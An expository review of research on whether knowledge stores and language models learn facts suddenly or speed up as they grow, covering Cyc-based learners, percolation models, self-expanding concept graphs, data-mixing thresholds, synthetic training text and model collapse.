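An earlier experiment did follow a store of facts as it grew. Sharma and Forbus (2010), in *Modeling the Evolution of Knowledge and Reasoning in Learning Systems*, removed almost all the facts from ResearchCyc and let the program recover them. The program started with Cyc's basic definitions and 5,180 randomly chosen facts. The other facts, about 491,000, stood in for a library it could learn from.

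In each round, the program tried to answer every question it could form. The researchers then looked through its failed attempts for the people, places and events it had needed facts about, and added every fact in the library that mentioned them. For example, to find out whom Bill Clinton knows, the program might need to work out who Chelsea Clinton's mother is. If it couldn't, the researchers added every fact in the library that mentioned Chelsea Clinton.

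| Round | Facts | Answers | Share of questions answered | New answers per 1,000 facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,180 | 3 | 0.07% | – |
| 1 | 66,171 | 1,426 | 29.7% | 23 |
| 2 | 143,922 | 4,853 | 37.5% | 44 |
| 3 | 159,298 | 5,984 | 42.4% | 74 |
| 4 | 165,050 | 6,480 | 44.4% | 86 |
| 5 | 165,992 | 6,548 | 44.7% | 72 |

In the first round, the number of answers rose from three to more than a thousand. The store grew almost 13-fold in that round, in a single batch, so the rise could have been sudden or gradual. Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument about pairs of facts could explain a gradual rise. If answers increase with the square of the number of facts, three answers should become about 490. The actual figure is three times that, but with only three answers at the start, luck could explain much of the difference.

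The last column shows that, for the first four rounds, each batch of facts brought more answers per fact than the one before. The take-off view depends on this kind of feedback. Part of the increase arose because new facts also introduced new people and places to ask about, and the number of questions rose from 4,023 to 14,645. The feedback did not lead to take-off. Growth almost stopped after the fourth round, with a third of the library in the store, because the program's failed questions no longer led it to the rest.

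Two years later, *Modeling the Evolution of Knowledge in Learning Systems* (Sharma and Forbus, 2012) repeated the experiment from three starting points and added a second way of learning. In each round, the program chose one relation and collected all the facts that used it, instead of collecting everything about an item. This version stopped with only 5% of the library. It answered fewer questions overall but needed fewer facts for each answer.

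The table in the first paper implies that the share of questions answered rose about 600-fold while the number of stored facts grew 32-fold. Both papers mistakenly give the rise in the share as 637%, and the second contrasts this with a 3,104% rise in facts, as if reasoning had improved more slowly than the store grew.

Growth was also very uneven across subjects. Coverage rose from 7.9% to 58% of the geographical regions in the library, but only from 1.4% to 2% of the people. The library had an average of 11.3 facts for each region and 2.1 for each person. Sharma and Forbus concluded that a learner of this kind would keep adding to its knowledge of subjects where it already had some minimum, while its knowledge of other subjects would stagnate. They did not measure that minimum.

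The simple percolation formula would not have predicted this result, because with 2.1 links per item it puts more than 80% of the items in one cluster. Part of the reason may be that many facts about a person, such as a date of birth, do not give the program another person to learn about.

A recent system that uses a language model to build its store shows a similar pattern on a small scale. *GRACE* (2026) describes a knowledge base built from 100 scientific papers, starting with their abstracts and introductions. In each round, a checker approves new claims and adds them to the store. The checkers are meant to be human experts, but this test used a language model instead. Accuracy on 334 questions rose in every round, from 14.1% with the abstracts alone to 49.1% after three rounds. The average number of unresolved claims per paper fell from 10.0 to 4.6. That number should have grown if each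 approved claim had led to more than one new claim, but the system was using up a fixed set of papers.

### Percolation in a neural network

Researchers cannot count the links between facts inside a language model, but they can train one on an artificial language in which they know every fact. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues built such a language for *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), with 900 entities and 18,000 properties divided equally among ten classes. Its grammar resembles simple English, and each entity can appear only with certain properties. For instance, a man can walk or be tall, and a telephone can ring.

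Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a constant supply of new sentences. The model learned in three phases. Within about 100 training steps, it was producing grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy at combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly rose from almost zero to perfect. Its accuracy at matching entities with descriptive properties stayed nearly flat until around 10,000 steps and then began to climb.

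Two other tasks, unscrambling sentences and writing sentences around given words, improved shortly after the second and third phases began. The training loss also fell at these points, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the improvements.

Lubana and colleagues estimated that a model that had only memorised pairs of entities and properties would score about 15% on the descriptive test, and 20% at most. In the third phase, the trained model reached 30 to 35%, so it must have inferred that some pairs were valid without having seen them together.

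Percolation is one possible explanation. Suppose the training text shows that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk. A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", and the model can predict that lawyers can be stoic too. No path connects these words to "telephone" and "ring", which belong to a separate cluster. Once enough pairs of entities and properties have appeared, most of those in a class join one cluster, and the model can treat every combination within that cluster as valid.

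For a network of this kind, with E entities and K properties, the threshold is about √(E × K) pairs. A class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties would reach it after about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs. The formula implies that with four times as many properties, the third phase should begin after twice as many training steps. It does not give the actual number of steps, because that depends on how quickly the model learns each pair.

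Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this square-root pattern in the descriptive test. In the unscrambling task, the delay instead grew as K to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties meant about eight times as many steps. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

The theory also covers only the gentler of the two main changes. It predicts a bend, like the one at c = 1, and the third phase is a change in slope after a flat stretch. The much sharper rise at about 1,000 steps hardly depended on the number of descriptive properties. It happened just as the model first reached its best performance on grammar, so the model may have needed one skill before it could gain the other. Such a dependence is closer to a rule with two premises than to clusters joining up.

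Grokking is a different kind of sudden change, in which a model fits its training examples and then, much later, starts to do well on new ones. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) links it to implicit reasoning, in which a model combines facts internally without writing out the steps. For example, to answer "Where was Maria's teacher born?", the model has to identify the teacher and then recall the teacher's birthplace. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines whether the internal mechanisms that form during grokking transfer to other uses.

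Grokking would not by itself be evidence of a threshold in the number of facts. The model trains repeatedly on the same examples, so the jump comes with more training rather than more facts. Lubana and colleagues stress this difference because their model rarely saw the same sentence twice. To test for a threshold in facts, researchers would have to train separate models on different numbers of facts, each for long enough to grok, and compare their final scores.

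### Graphs that a model expands by itself

Markus Buehler, a materials scientist at MIT, has made the strongest claims that a self-expanding store of facts reaches a critical point. In *Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks* (2025), he used a language model trained on texts about biological and biologically inspired materials. The model answers a question and includes a small graph of concepts and relations in its reasoning. A program merges this graph into a larger one, and the model writes its next question about the concepts it has just added.

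The main run started with a request to discuss an interesting idea in its field and lasted about 1,000 rounds. The final graph had 3,835 concepts and 11,910 links. A second run of about 500 rounds, on impact-resistant materials, produced 2,180 concepts and 6,290 links.

In the main run, the graph grew linearly, by about 4 concepts and 12 links a round, which corresponds to p = 0 in the growth equation dK/dt = cKᵖ. The existing graph determined the model's questions, but a larger graph did not speed up growth. Buehler emphasises that growth did not level off either. But the model generated all the content itself, and it could keep adding concepts whether or not they were true or useful.

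The largest connected cluster grew in step with the whole graph, with no sign of a percolation jump. This is expected because each question started from concepts already in the graph, and an average of about six links per concept is far above the percolation threshold.

Some other measures did change abruptly. One was the k-core, a group in which every concept has at least k links to others in the group. The highest k rose in steps to 11, and the group with the highest k shrank suddenly around round 700. Buehler attributes the steps to reorganisation of the graph. But k is a whole number, so it can only move in steps, even if the graph fills in steadily. When k rises by one, fewer concepts meet the stricter requirement, so the group can shrink at once. Gradual growth can therefore look like a jump, as it can with an all-or-nothing score.

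The follow-up, Buehler (2025), in *Self-Organizing Graph Reasoning Evolves into a Critical State for Continuous Discovery*, argues that the graph drives itself to a critical point and remains there. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. The standard example is a sandpile that keeps returning to the slope at which avalanches begin. Buehler compares two kinds of entropy, which here measure how varied the graph is. Structural entropy depends on how the concepts are linked. Semantic entropy depends on how similar their names are in meaning, according to a separate language model. He combines them in one number:

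D = (structural − semantic) / (structural + semantic)

D settled at about −0.03, so semantic entropy was about 6% higher. Buehler interprets this as a surplus of possible meanings over actual connections, which keeps discovery going.

D may be negative simply because of how semantic entropy is calculated. Buehler gives every pair of concepts a similarity score, so the calculation treats almost every concept as linked to almost every other. This kind of entropy is close to its maximum in such a dense network and lower in one with only six links per concept. A random graph of the same size would therefore probably have a negative D too, but Buehler did not make that comparison.

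He also found that about 12% of the links joined concepts with very different meanings, and that this share stayed stable as the graph grew. He calls these links surprising and treats the stable share as a hallmark of criticality. But the share would stay stable in any process that keeps adding the same mix of links. The 12% figure also needs a baseline. If, say, 30% of random pairs of concepts are equally dissimilar, the model links distant concepts less often than chance would predict.

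The claim of a phase transition is based on the correlation between the two entropies, which goes from positive to strongly negative near round 400. By then, both entropies had risen quickly and levelled off. When two curves are nearly flat, their correlation depends on small fluctuations, and its sign can change without any change in what the system can do. The analysis also covers only one series of graphs. Buehler acknowledges that a deeper demonstration of self-organised criticality would need further tests, including whether the same patterns appear at different scales.

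Buehler measures the shape of a graph, but his titles and abstracts refer to discovery. The first paper says that the method produces ideas that "transcend rote summarization". A new link between distant concepts in the graph may be false or already known to people. The follow-up does not test whether any of the surprising links are true, or whether the model answers questions better with the graph from round 800 than with the one from round 200. That comparison would show whether anything useful changed at round 400.

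## Whether language models absorb facts from text suddenly

Several research teams have studied how language models absorb facts by training them on text about invented people, because nobody can list every fact in a large collection of web pages or say how often each one appears. A program gives each person a random name, birth date, university and employer, and writes these details up in ordinary sentences. A model cannot infer these random details from the rest of its training text, so if it answers questions about them correctly much more often than it would by guessing, it has stored the facts.

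### Storage in proportion to size

Language models trained only on biographies show no jump in stored knowledge as their size increases. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people and measured the stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and picking one university out of 300 takes about 8.2 bits. Each biography contained about 48 bits besides the name. They calculated the stored amount from the model's loss on the words that carry the facts, so partly learned facts counted too.

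When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The number of layers and their width made little difference.

A model with twice as many parameters can therefore hold twice as many facts, and researchers can calculate in advance when it will be full. A model with 100 million parameters, for example, has room for about 3.8 million of these biographies, and its learning levels off after that.

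### Mixing the facts with web text

Developers train general-purpose models on mixtures of text, not on facts alone. In OLMo 2, a recent family of open models, over 95% of the training tokens came from web pages and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how models learn facts from such a mixture. They combined invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, and used the mixture to train Pythia models, an open family of many sizes. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of the training text from the biographies.

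Each invented person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Every time a biography appeared, the program shuffled its five sentences and picked a new wording for each, so the model could not simply memorise one passage. To test whether the model had learned a fact, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched "St. Louis, MO" exactly. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

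The first experiment compared models of different sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens of text that included biographies of 320,000 people. At each share of biographies from 10% to 40%, small models learned almost nothing about the people. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. This threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the text.

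They then kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the mixing ratio. The table gives averages over three training runs from different random starting points.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

This is a flat stretch followed by a steep climb, much like the bend in percolation. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn about seemed to change more abruptly. Its accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. But Gu and colleagues didn't test any ratios in between, so the climb could have had the same shape.

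All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the threshold, because the validation loss, which changes continuously, showed the same pattern. Too little repetition might explain it, since a higher mixing ratio also means that each biography appears more often in training. The 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 100 times at a ratio of 0.1 and about 400 times at 0.4. To test this explanation, Gu and colleagues trained the model 16 times longer at a ratio of 0.2, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero, although Allen-Zhu and Li's models had needed only 1,000 appearances to reach their full capacity.

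If only the number of appearances mattered, halving the mixing ratio would double the training a model needs. This was roughly true at ratios above 0.4, but below 0.4 the training needed grew much faster. Gu and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the runs at ratios of 0.3 and above. The curve predicts that a model needs about ten times as much training at 0.25 as at 0.4, compared with 1.6 times if only the number of appearances mattered. At 0.25, the model actually needed more than twice as much training as the curve predicted. These runs cannot show whether a model would never learn the biographies at a ratio of 0.2 or would just take impractically long.

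The threshold also appeared in tasks that require a procedure, such as calculating the slope of a line through two points. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page that contained the word "slope" with clean worked examples, and mixed the result with ordinary web text. As model size or the mixing ratio increased, accuracy again stayed low and then rose sharply. At a ratio of 0.4, the model had seen less than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of the test problems, so it must have learned a method.

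In another task, the model had to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99. It reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. Always answering 99 would have scored 26%.

### Why a model with room to spare stores nothing

Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters can store 140 million bits, roughly eight times the approximately 17 million bits in the 320,000 biographies, including the names. Yet the model stored none of the biographies at a mixing ratio of 0.2.

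Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture of text, so an ideally trained model would use each bit of capacity where it lowers that loss most. The facts therefore compete for capacity with everything the model could learn from the web.

The frequency f of a fact is the share of all the model's predictions that depend on it. Storing one more bit about that fact lowers the average loss by f. Every invented person appears equally often, so a bit stored about the last biography lowers the loss as much as a bit stored about the first.

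Web text gives diminishing returns, because a model learns the most useful patterns first. Suppose the loss on web text falls towards a minimum, and the remaining gap is

A × M^(−a)

where M is the capacity that the model devotes to web text, and A and a are positive constants. Researchers have often observed this kind of curve when they train models of different sizes. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) traces the effect of size on loss to limited capacity alone, although it does so in a much simpler model whose representations of words are random and fixed.

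The gain from one more bit spent on web text is the slope of that curve, multiplied by the share of web text in the mixture:

(1 − r) × a × A × M^(−(a+1))

A fact is worth storing only if f is larger than the gain from web text. That gain shrinks as models grow, and at some size it falls below f.

The table shows an example with a = 0.3. The unit of size is the smallest model's capacity, and the gain from web text is 1 at that size. Each bit of facts brings a gain of 0.2, and all the facts together would take up 0.3 units.

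| Model size | Gain from the next bit if all capacity goes to web text | Share of facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 3.6 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 100% |

The model of size 3 could fit every fact into a tenth of its capacity, but web text is still the better use of that space. The two uses become equally good at a size of about 3.45. Above that, all added capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored them all, at 3.75. A 9% increase in size therefore takes the model from storing none of the facts to storing all of them.

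The minimum frequency at which a model can store a fact falls as M^(−(a+1)), where M is the model's size. With a = 0.3, doubling the model's size cuts this minimum by a factor of about 2.5, and a model ten times larger can store facts that are 20 times rarer.

Gu and colleagues' main theorem gives the same result without assuming any particular curve for web text, as long as the biographies and the web text share no information. An ideal learner stores no facts if its capacity is below a threshold, and all of them if its capacity exceeds that threshold by at least the size of the whole set of facts. The change is therefore steep but not instantaneous, and it looks sudden when the facts would fill only a small part of the model.

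The theorem predicts a steeper climb in accuracy than the experiments showed. If the 70-million-parameter model stores the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, its accuracy should go from zero to 100% as the mixing ratio rises from 0.25 to about 0.28. Even at 1 bit per parameter, accuracy should reach 100% by a ratio of about 0.33. In the experiments, it had reached only 58% at 0.45.

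The theory explains why there is a threshold much better than it explains the exact shape of the climb. One reason may be that real training stops before the model is ideal. The facts were also not equally easy to learn. In one run at a ratio of 0.4, the model had learned 51% of the majors but only 17% of the birth dates, which combine a day, a month and a year.

### Text that a model cannot learn from

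An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li provides a check on this explanation. If the rest of the text contained nothing a model could learn, the facts would have no competition, and the model should learn them with longer training even at a low mixing ratio. Allen-Zhu and Li drew one-eighth of their training text from a set of useful biographies. The other seven-eighths described 100 million other people, most of whom appeared only once.

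With 100 appearances of each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much as models trained on the useful biographies alone. Longer training shrank the gap from 20-fold to 3-fold at 300 appearances and 1.3-fold at 1,000. The models learned this much at a mixing ratio of 0.125, whereas Gu and colleagues' model had learned nothing after 3,000 appearances at a higher ratio, 0.2. That difference would be expected if learnable web text takes up capacity and random biographies do not.

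Competition for capacity does not explain the 20-fold loss itself, because the models learned almost nothing from the junk. It also does not explain why the loss fell to 2-fold when Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker at the start of every useful biography, much like a website's name before its text. The marker did not make the facts more frequent. Irrelevant text therefore seems to slow learning in a second way, which the theory leaves out.

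The largest models in Gu and colleagues' experiments point to the same gap. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, and one with 6.9 billion parameters on only 1 billion tokens. Both had a threshold in the mixing ratio. But the larger model had only 10,000 people to learn about, whose biographies would fill less than 0.01% of its capacity, and after so little training it was probably far from full. Slow learning is a more likely cause of its threshold than limited capacity.

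### Learning more from fewer facts

According to the theory, making each fact slightly more frequent can raise all of them above the threshold. Gu and colleagues used this prediction to find two remedies for low mixing ratios.

One remedy is to delete some of the facts. If the biographies keep the same share of the text but describe fewer people, each person appears more often. The researchers tried this on a model with 410 million parameters at a mixing ratio of 0.2.

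| People in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

If these percentages refer to all 1.28 million people, as the pattern suggests, the model learned roughly 94% of the facts about the 320,000 people and 71% of the facts about the 720,000.

The drop between 720,000 and 800,000 people is one of the sharpest changes in the study. Adding 11% more people to the training text eliminated nearly all of what the model would otherwise have known about the rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if learning sped up once a system had enough facts. The comparison is worth repeating from several random starting points, since chance can also separate two neighbouring runs. Gu and colleagues did not have the computing power to repeat every experiment, but in the runs they did repeat, with the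 smaller model, accuracy varied by only about 3 percentage points.

The second remedy is to restate facts briefly, so that more of them fit into the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues tested this with the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies and ten paraphrases of each. They added short entries with only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and continued training an existing model at a mixing ratio of 0.1. When the short entries equaled 10% of the original biography text, each fact appeared roughly twice as often, and the model learned four times as many birth dates. At 30%, each fact appeared roughly three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many. Learning grew much faster than the frequency of the facts, which suggests a threshold, here with real people and varied text.

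### A plateau during training

Learning can also look sudden within a single training run. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies, without any web text, and tracked their loss on the words that carry the facts. A model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level an ideal model would reach without knowing anything about any individual. Finally, the model began to connect people with their details, and the loss fell again.

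The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of appearances per person.

The model was changing even while the loss was flat. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to control which earlier words influence a prediction. To recall where someone studied, the model has to connect its prediction to the person's name. Until it does, the corrections from each wrong answer are spread over irrelevant words, so the model learns very slowly.

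Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving a model's attention patterns at different stages and making new models use them from the start. Patterns from late in the plateau helped the new models learn faster. With patterns from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. The original model's attention to names also increased throughout the plateau, so a researcher who measured it would have seen signs of the coming change that were not visible in the loss.

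The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others. The model learned the recall mechanism from the more frequent people and could then use it for everyone else, although too much imbalance slowed learning again. The model also ended up with more knowledge when training started with a small group of people and added the rest later.

This plateau is consistent with Gu and colleagues' results at high mixing ratios, where training time grew in proportion to the rarity of the facts. It does not explain why the model had still learned nothing from the biographies after each had appeared 3,000 times. Competition with web text explains that result better.

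Zucchet and colleagues also found that a model can lose knowledge suddenly, which matters for any system meant to keep learning. When they trained a finished model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the people it had already learned about collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new text helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

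### Predicting which facts a model will know

Gu and colleagues' theory uses only the loss on web text to predict how quickly the frequency threshold falls as models grow. To test this, they made biographies of 10,000 invented people 1% of the training text, and divided the people into 100 groups whose biographies appeared at very different frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%.

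The loss on web text gave a = 0.283, so the threshold should be inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. A model ten times larger should therefore have been able to learn facts 19 times rarer, and the actual figure was about 14. The prediction was fairly good given that it used no information about the biographies, but it gives only the rate at which the threshold falls. A forecaster would still need to measure the threshold at one model size to know where it lies.

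They also tested the idea on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Nobody knows how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training text, so they used the monthly page views of the related Wikipedia article as a substitute. For each model, they looked for the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. In three families of open models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, at a different rate in each family.

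Next, they fitted one line to 30 models from several families, and it closely predicted the results for OLMo models, which they had left out of the fit. They also used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's models from the facts the models could recall. Their estimate for GPT-4 was 514 billion parameters, but the 95% confidence interval, 80 billion to 3.3 trillion, is too wide to be of much use.

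PopQA supports the power law but is weak evidence for a jump. The researchers chose the 60% level as a cutoff, and they would have found such a level even if accuracy rose gradually with popularity.

Small models' biography scores would have been a poor basis for a forecast. At a low mixing ratio, every model below the threshold scores no better than guessing, so a developer who tested only those models might conclude that the biographies were useless and drop them. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) concerns a related problem, that the best mixing ratio in a small experiment may be wrong for a longer training run. It attributes this to differences in how often the runs repeat the high-quality text. It measures loss rather than facts learned, so it does not test the threshold directly.

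Gu and colleagues found a sharp change that a forecaster could largely predict from smoother measurements, at least for simple facts in a controlled mixture. The change is sharp because every invented person appears equally often, so all the facts become worth storing at almost the same model size. Real facts vary enormously in how often they appear, and Gu and colleagues expect the change to be less apparent in varied collections such as Wikipedia. As models grew, they would pass the threshold for the most common facts first and rarer ones later, so their total knowledge could grow smoothly even if they learned each fact suddenly.

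## Whether language models that learn from their own output speed up

In the experiments with invented biographies, researchers supplied the training text. In other systems, a language model writes training text, or an agent gathers facts from the web. If the take-off view is right, what such a system learns in one round should make its next round more productive.

A single improvement can't show whether a model's learning is speeding up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a gain recursive if a system helps to build a successor that needs less work for its own next improvement, or that improves more with the same resources. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from each system to the next. Suppose a model raises its test score from 40% to 50% with 1,000 hours of computing. If its successor gets from 50% to 60% in 800 hours, that is a recursive gain.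 If the successor needs 1,500 hours, the system is still improving, but it gains less per hour of computing than before.

### Rewriting a small library

Language models learn a fact poorly from a single mention, so they pick up little from a small collection of specialist documents. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* by generating more text from the documents. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. From 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens, it produced 455 million tokens of new text.

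The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on this text, then tested it without access to the books on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on the original books alone made the model worse, and simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph's text.

Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points, or about 2 if the gain was spread evenly from 1.3 million tokens upwards. The first doubling took 1.3 million tokens and the last took about 228 million. Learning therefore slowed as knowledge accumulated, whereas any positive p in the growth equation would have made it speed up.

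Yang and colleagues explain the slowdown with a model of a network. EntiGraph can state connections that the books leave implicit, but it adds no facts from outside them. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the new text may link A to C directly. If the links are random, the share of pairs that the method can eventually connect has the same formula as the probability, in percolation, that two random items are both in the largest cluster. With an average of two outgoing links per item, the share levels off at about 63%.

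Letting the system build on its own new links could help it reach this ceiling sooner but would not raise it. Each new link is a shortcut between two items that a path already joined, so it never connects separate clusters. The original books therefore determine the ceiling. The model predicts fast growth, then slower growth, then a plateau. Its formula closely fits the measured accuracy, although the experiment stopped before any plateau appeared.

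EntiGraph went through only one round, and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, wrote the text. The result was more than a copy of what the stronger model remembered, since GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the same questions without the books. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not yet enable bootstrapping", in which a model would write its own training text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) covers later work, including Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which also starts from existing text, applying a text generator to a model's whole training collection to produce a vast new one.

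### Learning to write better notes

SEAL, a method from MIT, has a model write its own training text and trains it to write better text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. A copy of the model trains on the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers train the model to produce more lists like the ones that led to the best answers.

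On SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions, a model trained directly on the passages answered 33.5% correctly. Adding its own lists to the training text raised this to 39.7% before the outer loop and 47.0% after it. By then, the lists also worked better than training text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. SEAL therefore comes closer to the take-off view's premise than EntiGraph does, because the model became better at learning from a passage. However, the rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is the total gain from the outer loop and doesn't show how each round compared with the one before.

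A second test used a simplified set of visual puzzles from ARC, an earlier version of the benchmark behind ARC-AGI-3. The model chose from a list of training settings and ways to vary the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% after it. These figures come from eight puzzles with five attempts each, or 8 and 29 successes out of 40. The researchers picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right settings, and settings chosen by people still did better.

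For SEAL, people supplied the passages, questions and correct answers, as well as the instruction to list implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an open model, Qwen3-8B, could write its own instructions for making training text. The model also chose some of the training settings. In each iteration it proposed five instructions and tried each one three times on 50 passages, for a total of 750 attempts.

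The instructions the model wrote did about as well as SEAL's request for implications. When the researchers also showed the model its best and worst earlier instructions, it did better, peaking at 45.1%. The best instruction written by people, which asked for the passage to be rewritten in several ways, reached 50.3%.

The model's proposals also quickly became similar. Showing it earlier results helped for a while but could make this happen faster, because the model kept proposing variations on what had worked. Cheong and colleagues suggest that such a system may need an explicit reward for novelty. Their experiment allowed only one round of self-improvement per passage, so it can't rule out gains over a longer sequence, though a system that stops trying new ways of learning is unlikely to keep finding better ones.

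### Agents that look for what they lack

An agent can also bring in new text by searching for it. *SearchArt* (2026), a report from Huawei Cloud, describes an agent that builds a graph of facts from the web. It starts from little-known subjects in Wikipedia and repeats the following cycle:

1. It writes search queries that go beyond what the graph already contains.
2. It extracts relations from the pages it finds, with references to the supporting evidence.
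3. It adds these relations to the graph.
4. It looks for gaps, such as an entity with few links or a sequence of events with a missing step, and searches for those.

The last step addresses two problems in earlier systems. NELL kept looking for countries long after it had found most of them. Sharma and Forbus's learner stopped with most of its library unread, because the questions it failed to answer no longer led it to anything new. An agent that looks for sparse areas of its graph can leave a topic it has mostly covered and find new questions when its old ones stop helping.

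A growing graph is still weak evidence of take-off. Almost every web page mentions several things that have pages of their own, so one search can easily suggest more than one further search. The reproduction ratio of possible searches is then above 1 from the start, and the available computing power limits how fast the graph grows. If each search takes the same amount of computing and yields the same number of facts, the graph grows linearly, as Buehler's did. With feedback, the number of correct new facts per search would rise.

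After several rounds of expansion, the system merges different names for the same thing. Huawei's team then uses the graph to make difficult questions for training another model. That model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 70.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. This shows that the graph is useful as training material, but not whether a larger graph is easier to extend. The web pages came from outside the system, and the team checked the questions in several stages before training on them.

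Meta has measured feedback more directly in KernelEvolve, an agent that writes kernels. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. *Experience Graphs* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each attempt's program, measured speed and any errors in a database, with links to the attempts before and beside it. An agent starting a new task can then look up similar tasks, begin from their best programs and avoid approaches that failed.

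In a controlled comparison, agents that reused earlier sessions reached a target speed about ten times faster than agents without a memory, and used 52% fewer tokens per valid solution. Past work clearly made new work more efficient, but this comparison doesn't show whether learning accelerates. To find that out, Meta would have to compare memories of several sizes, for instance with 100, 200 and 400 earlier sessions, and see whether the gains grow or shrink.

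There are two reasons to expect these gains to shrink. First, Liao and colleagues report a trade-off between exploring and anchoring, in which an agent that starts from an earlier solution may stay close to it and miss a better design. This resembles the loss of variety that Cheong and colleagues saw. Second, the chip limits how fast a kernel can run. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however much the agent remembers.

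Liao and colleagues also want to train models on the stored attempts, so that better models produce better attempts for the next round of training. That would test the take-off view more fully, since both the model and its memory would improve. But mistakes in the memory would do more harm. Gao and colleagues suggest labelling each memory entry with its source, when it applies, and whether it was observed, inferred or guessed. Without these labels, an agent can mistake an earlier model's prediction for a fact and build on it.

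### When a model learns only from earlier models

If each model in a series learns only from the previous model's output, with no new data, the models can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. A simple calculation shows that this can happen even if every model copies the previous one without bias.

Suppose a collection of text mentions a rare fact ten times. A model learns exactly how common each fact is and writes a new collection of the same length. Each later model does the same, learning only from the collection before it. Each mention leads on average to one mention in the next collection, so the reproduction ratio is exactly 1. The actual number of mentions varies by chance, and at a ratio of 1 it always reaches zero eventually, after which no later model can recover the fact.

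| Mentions at the start | Chance the fact is gone after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.1% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | near 0 | near 0 | 14% |

Rare facts disappear first, and common ones take their place. An average score on common knowledge could stay the same for many generations while this happens. The loss is faster if the models slightly favour typical statements. For example, if each mention of a rare fact leads to an average of only 0.9 mentions in the next generation, ten mentions shrink to an average of 3.5 after ten generations.

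If the original text makes up half of every collection, the fact always has at least five mentions, and the count usually stays within two or three of ten.

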